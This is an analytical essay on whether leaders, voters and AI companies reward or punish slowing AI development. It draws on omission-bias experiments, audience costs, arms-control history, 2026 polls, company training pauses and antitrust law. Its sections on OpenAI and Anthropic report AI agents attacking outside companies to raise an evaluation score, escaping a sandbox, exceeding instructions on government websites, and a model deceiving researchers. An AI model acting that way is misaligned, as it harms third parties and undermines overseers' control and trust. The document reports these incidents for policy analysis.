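The company in the last row has to approve its own training runs. If the audience saw those approvals as acts, it would blame the company for continuing unless holding back would do more than twice as much harm as training. Companies therefore have a reason to describe the next model as something that would arrive anyway, and their critics have a reason to name the people who approved it. But if audiences mostly excuse what is normal, describing training as an act may change little, because AI companies normally train new models.

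A weight of 0.5 matches the reluctant participants in the vaccine experiment, who accepted a vaccine risk half as high as the risk of the disease, but it is probably too low for most people. In the brain-damage experiment, the risk of doing nothing was a third higher than the risk of treatment. Someone who followed this rule with a weight below 0.75 would have preferred to do nothing, but few participants had that preference. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated the wrongness of causing an injury at 20.0 on average and the corresponding omission at 11.8, a ratio of about 0.6. For littering, the ratio was about 0.8. At a weight of 0.8, the leader in the AI example would expect 120 units of blame for letting development continue and 100 for slowing it, and so would slow it.

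None of these ratios measures votes, and the rule is a simplification. Baron and Ritov found little sign that omission bias is stronger for losses than for gains, as it would be if people just gave acts more weight. In one of their experiments, 62 students compared two investors who got the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the other choice would have paid more, 68% thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better, whether the result was a profit or a loss. When the other choice would have paid less, most thought the investor who had switched would feel better.

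People may therefore give extra credit for actions that turn out well. A leader who slows AI may struggle to get this credit, because nobody can show voters the accident that a slowdown prevented. The investors in the experiment, by contrast, knew exactly what the other choice would have earned.

Timing makes the leader's incentives worse. A slowdown does harm within months, while a disaster may come after the leader has left office. If the leader in the table has a duty to protect, but also a 50% chance of escaping blame by leaving office first, the expected blame for continuing falls from 135 to 67.5. Even with the duty, the leader then expects more blame for slowing down than for continuing.

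### Testing this on AI policy

These experiments concern illness, games and everyday wrongdoing, and people may judge AI differently because they know less about it and can imagine much larger harms. A direct test would keep the harm the same and vary only what happens if no one acts.

In one version, participants would read that companies may release AI models unless the president blocks them. The president does nothing, and a newly released model causes an accident that kills 1,000 people. In another version, models stay off the market unless the president approves them. The president approves the same model, and the same accident follows. In two more versions, the model never reaches the market, and 1,000 patients die without the treatment it would have discovered. The president blocked the model in one of these versions and never approved it in the other. Participants would say how much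 they blamed the president and whether they would vote for the president again. Researchers could estimate *w* for AI directly by varying the number of deaths.

If the effect is as large as the average in the 2022 meta-analysis, about 80 people per version would usually be enough to detect it. Researchers would also want to know whether a stated duty to protect the public, or an earlier AI accident, changes the result, which would take a much larger experiment. They would need around 600 people per version to detect reliably that a duty cuts the effect in half.

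If participants blamed the president equally for approving the model and for failing to block it, blame for the accident would not depend on whether release required approval. If they blamed approval much more, requiring it would give leaders a personal reason for caution that they lack when companies can release models freely.

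## Whether voters punish leaders for slowing AI or for letting it run

Blame matters to a leader mainly when it affects their chances of staying in office. No election has yet tested how voters treat a leader who deliberately slowed AI development, so most of the evidence comes from how voters and legislators have responded to threats of war, arms control and disaster prevention. Polls from 2026 show what Americans think about the pace of AI, but those opinions matter little to a leader unless they change votes.

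### Promises to act and promises not to act

An *audience cost* is the support a leader loses for breaking a public commitment. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, credit the political scientist James Fearon with developing the idea in 1994. Because a president who publicly threatens an invader and then does nothing loses support at home, foreign governments have a reason to believe the threat. The size of this loss is hard to measure in real crises, because leaders avoid making threats they may have to abandon, so in 2007 Michael Tomz used a survey experiment. Approval was 16 points lower for a president who threatened to intervene and backed down than for one who stayed out from the start. Asked why they disapproved, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

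A president can lose support just for making a threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, called this a "belligerence cost" and separated it from the cost of being inconsistent. Similarly, some voters might punish a president for proposing to slow AI at all, and others for proposing it and then doing nothing.

Levy and colleagues asked whether voters also punish leaders who promise to stay out of a war and then join it, as Woodrow Wilson did in 1917. They surveyed 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. The US president either threatened to send troops if the attack continued or said the United States would stay out. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or did not. Some participants also read that a president who changed course had new information about American interests, and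 that military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president was 22 points less popular after backing out of a threat, and 12 points less popular after entering a war he had promised to stay out of. But presidents who kept their word were about equally popular whether they fought or stayed out, so participants did not favour inaction in itself. However, the story did not mention casualties or results, so it may not have tested omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm caused by inaction.

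Voters may not reliably punish leaders who enter a war after promising to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a 2022 replication based on a survey in July and August 2021, again found that people punished presidents who abandoned a threat. But they supported a president who broke a promise to stay out just as much as one who behaved consistently.

Sending troops and slowing AI both depart from the default. If voters treat them alike, a president who promised to limit AI and then didn't would lose more support than one who promised to leave AI alone and later limited it. This would help people who want a slowdown only after a president had promised one, because a president who promised nothing could let development continue without breaking a commitment.

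An agreement with China would be different, because each government would promise *not* to do something. An American president who broke it by letting companies train a forbidden model would resemble one who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it, which voters punish less or not at all. China would therefore have little reason to expect American voters to hold a president to the deal.

Audience costs also do not necessarily make leaders cautious, because voters hold leaders to the course they have announced, whether or not it is safe. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because its leaders find it easier to stand firm and make an opponent back down. Higher costs also discourage opponents from starting disputes, and the overall effect would be more peace.

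Citing new information changed the results most. Presidents who dropped a threat for this reason were more popular than those who had stayed out all along. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty, new intelligence by slightly more. A president who had promised to let AI run could therefore probably reverse course after a serious warning without losing much support, if experts backed the decision.

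Researchers still disagree about why people punish leaders for broken threats. Levy and colleagues found that concern about whether other countries would believe future American promises mattered a good deal. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence that worry about the nation's reputation drives the punishment. If reputation abroad is the main reason, voters might punish a leader less for breaking a promise to them about AI than for failing to carry out a threat against an invader.

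### Why doves pay more for arms control

Some leaders find it harder than others to win approval for restraint. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) studies how US presidents get arms control treaties through the Senate. It defines "hawks" as those who will give up more spending at home for military strength than "doves" will. Senators know less than the president about whether the other country will keep its side of a deal, and they suspect that a dove would sign a bad one.

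Their model shows why the suspicion is reasonable. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on arms and its rival spends *n*, a politician's satisfaction is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *g* is higher for hawks. Suppose both countries spend 20%, and a treaty would cut both to 10%. The table gives the satisfaction of a hawk with a *g* of 0.8 and a dove with a *g* of 0.45.

| | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
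|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| Dove | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

The hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, but the dove gains even if the rival cheats, because the dove wanted to cut spending anyway. Senators can therefore infer that the rival is probably trustworthy when a hawk signs, but not when a dove does.

A dove can solve the problem by winning over a respected hawk in the Senate, usually by promising more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra price the "ratification premium". George W. Bush paid almost no premium for the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which passed with no votes against it despite complaints about weak verification. Barack Obama committed $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons to win support for New START, which had broadly similar terms, yet the treaty passed by only 71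 to 26, with the support of 32% of Republicans.

Jimmy Carter nearly managed the same with SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union signed in 1979. Sam Nunn, a Democrat influential on defence, wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year in real terms, while Carter had asked for 3%. In December, Carter announced an increase of around 4%. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

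These cases can't show that being a dove was the whole problem. Relations with Moscow had worsened before both Democratic presidents' treaties came up for approval, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkish beliefs are hard to tell apart from a wish to deny the other party a victory. Voters also played little part, and it was senators who punished Obama. In December 2010, most Americans supported New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it.

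A president known for fearing AI would probably face the same suspicion when presenting a deal with China. One who had championed American AI companies would have to concede less, but might also be less inclined to seek a deal. President Trump, for instance, has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Concessions made to win votes could also undo some of the restraint. To pass a limit on training, a president might have to agree to more money for military AI or new chip factories.

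### The missile gap

Opponents can attack restraint as weakness even when no weakness exists. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many American politicians and commentators warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. President Eisenhower, who wanted to hold down military spending, had photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union that gave little support to the warnings, but he did not publish them.

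John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign against Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president, and won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration still greatly expanded the American missile force.

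The 1960 election shows a limit to the advantage that hawks enjoy. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied forces in Europe during the Second World War, but his reputation did not protect his party from the charge of neglecting defence. The missile gap may not have decided the election, which was so close that almost any issue could have made the difference, including that year's recession and Kennedy's Catholicism.

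Secrecy would create a similar problem for a president who slowed AI. Companies or governments may not have released the strongest models, so an opponent could claim that China had pulled ahead, and the president might be unable to disprove it without revealing secrets.

### Voters reward relief more than prevention

A leader who slowed AI would need voters to reward prevention, and research on natural disasters suggests they may not. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending won votes for the president's party. A county that received $10 per person instead of $1 gave the party about 0.77 percentage points more of its vote, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection,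 had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage over a four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total once they allowed for interest and for protections wearing out. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, almost 16 times as much. Spending an extra $1 per person on preparedness would have cost about $291 million and left the public around $4 billion better off. The actual gain would probably have been somewhat smaller, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first and later ones may not work as well.

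The data did not support the obvious explanation, that voters have short memories. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term, and large projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

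A slowdown in AI would also produce a shared benefit, but it could be harder to win support for than flood defences because it would have visible losers, including shareholders and people who build data centres. Voters in the study neither rewarded nor punished presidents for preparedness. *The politics of distributing blame and credit* (Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys, 2023) reviews research finding that voters tend to punish politicians for failures more than they reward them for successes.

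Airport security is a partial exception. The US government invested heavily in it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that it did so because passengers can see the security measures. Voters might give more credit for AI safety rules that included something equally visible, such as public inspections, though the most visible measures are not always the most useful.

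### What Americans think about the pace of AI

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults described AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

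About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Most also thought it highly important to grow the economy. People rated each goal separately, so although their answers seem to favour a slowdown, they don't show which goal someone who wants human control, economic growth and a lead over China would give up first.

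Other polls from the autumn had similar results, though their questions differed. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question was about companies building superintelligence, which frames development as an act. People might answer differently if asked whether the government should stop American companies while Chinese ones continued.

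Support looks higher still for a specific bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A September headline from the news site Common Dreams read *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Poll support for a bill can fall once voters hear the arguments against it, so the figure is a weak guide to how the bill would fare in a campaign.

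Some people who dislike AI's effects still don't see its progress as anyone's decision. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, said that such a technology "progresses fast on its own" once it gets going, and that the speed did not really bother her. Voters who see AI this way have less reason to blame a president for its pace.

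But Theusch's worry also suggests how a slowdown might win votes. If it protected jobs, some voters would notice the benefit well before anyone knew whether it had prevented a disaster. Companies can use existing models to replace workers, though, so a pause on training more capable ones might leave Theusch's job at risk. A ban on driverless trucks could protect it without affecting frontier models. Politicians who want the votes of people worried about AI may therefore prefer to limit its everyday uses.

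### From opinions to votes

In one of the polls that found concern about AI's speed, voters cared less about AI than about any of the 12 other issues listed. The survey of 1,502 registered voters was commissioned by an organisation that Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York in 2026, launched that September. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the respondents said AI was moving too fast, and that both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public to decide its future instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. Sponsors with a cause tend to get polls that support it, but the low ranking is easier to believe because it is awkward for an organisation that wants AI to matter in elections.

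Political scientists call the importance voters give to an issue its "salience". When salience is low, a small group that cares strongly can outweigh a large one that does not. Suppose everyone votes, and a candidate who promises to slow AI gains the votes of 1% of the people who think it is moving too fast. Those people are 64% of adults in the Associated Press poll, so the candidate gains 0.64 percentage points. The candidate loses as much if the promise drives away about 1.8% of the 35% who think the pace is about right or too slow, so the majority's advantage disappears if the minority is about twice as likely to vote on the issue.

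Voters unhappy with a leader's handling of AI also need an alternative to vote for. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but Ortutay and Sanders found little sign that Democrats would benefit. About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

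The 2026 elections do not show that these attitudes changed many votes. Bores lost his race after the AI industry made him one of its top targets. The industry's opposition may not have caused his defeat, since candidates lose for many reasons, and one district is weak evidence about the country. But his loss could still deter other politicians from supporting limits on AI, because they can see that a prominent supporter of regulation attracted powerful opponents and lost, and that few voters would make up for such opposition.

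The November midterms are even harder to interpret. Data centres were prominent in several major races, but voters can object to a nearby data centre's noise or electricity use without having a view on how capable AI models should become. The Democrats' victory doesn't show how AI affected the result either, since voters were also judging the president and the economy. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI, or by asking the same voters before and after a campaign whether the issue had changed their choice.

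Legislators who do nothing can also blame their opponents. *The Effects of Blaming Others for Legislative Inaction* (Doherty and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) found in six survey experiments on legislative deadlock that voters thought less of a legislator who blamed others than of one who acknowledged the failure. But the blame also hurt the opposing party, and it had no immediate net effect on the legislator's electoral prospects. Members of Congress who fail to pass an AI law can therefore blame the other party without losing votes overall.

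### After a disaster, or after losing the lead to China

An AI disaster would make voters care far more about the issue, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the storm. Concern faded even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but a fall that large suggests that leaders would have a year or two after a disaster in which voters strongly supported limits on AI.

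Voters would probably also judge how the leader responded. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied US elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted much more strongly to what those officials did about it. If the same is true of AI, a president who had let development run could recover much of the lost support with emergency limits and payments to victims, which would weaken the incentive to act beforehand. But such a response might not be enough after a very large disaster. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief after Katrina, and the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

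Blame for an AI disaster would also be easy to spread. Schönhage and colleagues asked 1,073 local politicians in Norway to explain good or poor results in primary schools. The politicians were keen to blame higher levels of government for poor results, especially when their own party was not in the national government. American state officials could similarly blame the federal government, Congress could blame the president, and all of them could blame the AI company.

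A president who had slowed AI would find it harder to share the blame if China took the lead, because opponents could point to a particular decision and its date. The accusation could work even if the slowdown had not caused China's lead, just as the missile gap was a useful accusation though the gap did not exist. Current public opinion offers little protection. Fewer than half of Americans put great weight on competing with China, but they gave that answer while American companies were ahead, and news of a Chinese lead could change it as quickly as Sputnik changed views of Soviet technology.

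A president who let AI run could also lose the lead, but could at least say the government had not held American companies back. Letting AI run is therefore usually safer for a leader who cares only about the next election. That could change if a disaster seemed likely before the vote, or if China had also agreed to slow down and voters believed it was keeping its word.

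## What happens to companies that slow down, alone or together

An AI company's leaders answer to investors, customers and staff, who can leave, and their rivals may be only weeks behind. A company can slow down alone (*unilateral restraint*) or by agreement with rivals (*coordinated restraint*). In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for a while, and some of their customers sued them, alleging that they had agreed to slow down together.

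### How much time a pause buys

Suppose the leading developer pauses for *d* weeks and its closest rival is *g* weeks behind. The leader will reach the next level of capability *d* weeks late, and the rival will reach it *g* weeks after the leader would have without the pause. The first to arrive sets the frontier, so the pause delays the frontier by at most the smaller of *d* and *g*.

In the example below, developer A leads, B is 4 weeks behind and C is 20 weeks behind. The table shows when each one reaches the next level, in weeks after A would have reached it without a pause.

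| Who pauses | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 weeks |
| A, for 3 weeks | 3 | 4 | 20 | 3 weeks |
| A, for 26 weeks | 26 | 4 | 20 | 4 weeks |
| A and B, for 26 weeks | 26 | 30 | 20 | 20 weeks |
| A, B and C, for 26 weeks | 26 | 30 | 46 | 26 weeks |

A three-week pause uses up most of A's lead but leaves A in front. If A pauses alone for 26 weeks, it delays the frontier by only one week more than the three-week pause would, and it falls to third place. If B joins the 26-week pause, they delay the frontier five times as long as A could alone. A company considering a long pause therefore has a strong reason to want its nearest rival to pause too.

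The example assumes that B and C work at the same speed whatever A does, and that A resumes at its old speed. But B might hire A's frustrated engineers or rent the chips A isn't using, which would shorten the delay. A might also continue its research during the pause and then catch up quickly. On the other hand, if B and C depend on copying A's methods, a pause by A slows them too, and the delay could be longer than *g*.

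Dario Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic held back its first model, Claude, for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Claude came out in March 2023, so Anthropic could presumably have released it around September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by two or three months at most, and let OpenAI take the credit for starting the boom.

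A pause can cause delay, and it also gives the company time to make its own model safer. This safety benefit doesn't depend on *g*, but it doesn't extend to the rival's model.

### What company staff said in July

In a public statement in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). More than 1,100 people signed, including Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders (The AI Daily Brief, 2026, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*).

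An Axios headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. In Katja Grace's model, described earlier, this is true only when the risk of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so they mainly need to trust that the other will hold back. Some signers probably saw the risk as very high. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". People who fear a disaster that much need reliable ways to check on each other more than they need fines or subsidies.

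Critics called the statement naive about China and accused the companies of virtue signalling, or of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The table above partly answers the last objection, since a company that stops alone may delay AI development very little. But that doesn't excuse a leading company that refuses even a pause short enough to keep it ahead.

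### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused first. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. This was probably the same pause, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts only one before September and dates it to July.

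OpenAI paused training a second time on September 25, the same day it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. It also reported that an agent had escaped a "sandbox", a closed test environment, on September 20. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

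OpenAI's September pause covered training and evaluation of its latest models and any internal use of them with tools, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. It set no date for resuming, but would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company would decide for itself when it had met that condition, and it expected to pause again in future.

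Three days later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company called this a delay, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

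OpenAI's caution slowed some of its work, but the company still launched three other models that month, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had also slowed some of its work before November. After a summer review found that its models had escaped from test environments, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused nonessential training, 北京商报 reports.

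On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next-generation model by at least six weeks to make it harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety work.

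According to Amodei, no accident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's two training pauses, by contrast, followed incidents. A company that waits for an incident can explain its decision more easily, but it acts too late to prevent that incident.

A six-week delay by Anthropic may have little effect on the frontier. If Anthropic led by three weeks, it could delay the frontier by three weeks at most. If another company had a stronger unreleased model, Anthropic might not delay the frontier at all. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, since companies keep their strongest models private.

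### Delayed training and delayed release

Reports of these decisions often use "pause" for both delaying a model's release and delaying its training. The headline of Nolan's article refers to a pause on the *release* of Anthropic's next model, but the company delayed the model's pretraining (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Because Anthropic delayed this stage, the more capable model does not exist yet.

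When a company delays only a model's release, its staff can still use the model. They may even use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, in which case the company's most advanced internal AI keeps improving. Delaying release protects the public from misuse of the model and from faults in it. It does little to prevent harm that models cause while the company is still building or testing them, as happened at Hugging Face.

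A company that delays pretraining can still improve an older model through later stages of training or give it better tools. OpenAI's September pause was broader than Anthropic's because it also covered evaluations and internal use with tools. It would be useful for companies to report which of these activities they have stopped and for how long, and which models they still use in their own research.

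### Why a 7% rise says little about investors

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement, which counts against the idea that investors always punish a pause. But the rise was not necessarily a reward for restraint. The shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq only that month, and the opening price reflected everything investors had heard since Friday's close, including rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours, and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them may have bought shares for that reason.

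Even if the delay did cause the rise, investors may have had different reasons for welcoming it. Some may have thought better safety would prevent an expensive accident. Others may have taken the delay as evidence that Anthropic could wait without losing its lead, or expected it to reduce spending for a few weeks. Only the first group would clearly be rewarding caution itself.

Economists use an *event study* to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else that moves a share price. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, often from 100 or more earlier trading days. The difference between the actual return and the return this predicts is the "abnormal return":

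abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *b* is how strongly the share responds to the market, and *a* is its average return when the market is flat. Suppose *a* is zero, *b* is 2 and the market rose by 1% that day. The predicted return is 2%, so if the share rose by 7%, its abnormal return was 5 percentage points. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 points, they would be at least this large, in either direction, on about a fifth of ordinary days, so the rise would be weak evidence that the announcement mattered.

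Anthropic had too short a trading history for researchers to estimate *a* and *b* well. They would also want returns for the whole day, since an opening jump can disappear by the afternoon. They would want rivals' share prices too, because if those also rose, investors may have expected the rivals to gain customers from the delay.

Averaging investors' reactions to many announcements would help most. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 16 independent reactions would have a standard error of 1 point. So far, AI companies have announced only a handful of pauses. They also chose the timing, and may have avoided pausing when they expected investors to react badly.

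### Rivals, customers and critics

Rivals have endorsed restraint more readily than they have matched it. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz describes these as proposals for the future, with no matching delay from OpenAI. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts a company's competitive position. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

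Most customers had little reason to notice the pauses, because they kept the models they were already using. They did lose an improvement they had not yet seen, and the class action discussed below suggests that at least a few of them object.

Safety critics were protesting against Anthropic before the delay. Nolan reports that more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. To address some of these concerns, Amodei proposed a waiting period before companies could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. The protests suggest that a company with a reputation for caution may face stricter critics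 than one without.

President Trump treated calls for a slowdown as an attempt to help China. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China by a lot. He did not try to stop either company from pausing. Governments rarely order a company to train a model, so a president who opposes unilateral restraint can criticise it more easily than prevent it.

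### When a board acts and the staff object

Staff and investors can reverse a decision that a company's directors have the legal right to make. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

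People often cite the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a failed attempt to slow down AI, but its link to safety is disputed. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

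In 2023, the directors had the formal power to act but depended on people who could leave. They also explained themselves badly, and a clearer case might have won them more support. The pauses of 2026 were different because the chief executives announced them and many staff had publicly asked for a slower pace. A board that tried to impose a long pause against the wishes of its chief executive and staff would face a situation closer to the one in 2023, with much more money at stake.

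### Amodei's call for a joint slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons included AI's growing ability to build its successors, which had made progress much faster, and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the incident but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

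Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could happen in any order, and Amodei did not ask companies to stop training altogether.

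The first step would help with the others, because companies are more likely to hold back if they can verify that their rivals are doing so. As an analysis in Lawfare notes, Anthropic had already said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In Grace's middle range of risk, a conditional promise like this can be enough for everyone to hold back.

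Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to the essay on the day it appeared. Amodei had warned in the essay that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

### Why a joint slowdown needs a legal justification

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans agreements between separate parties "in restraint of trade". It therefore did not apply to Anthropic's decision to delay its own pretraining, which needed neither a competitor's consent nor a judge's approval. Two companies can also pause at the same time without breaking this law if each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot bring a case based on parallel behaviour alone and must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

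Once companies agree, courts ask what kind of agreement it is. They treat some kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which usually has three stages. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies must show that the agreement also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved these benefits with less harm.

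Plaintiffs would compare an agreement to slow AI to a cartel that limits output, while the companies would ask for the rule of reason. Courts could accept either argument. In a close parallel, the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. They settled, so no court decided how the law should treat an agreement to delay a technology. The carmakers were accused of delaying a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would argue that the delay itself protects people.

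The Supreme Court rejected such an argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition and does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. It said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that anyone who wanted one had to ask Congress.

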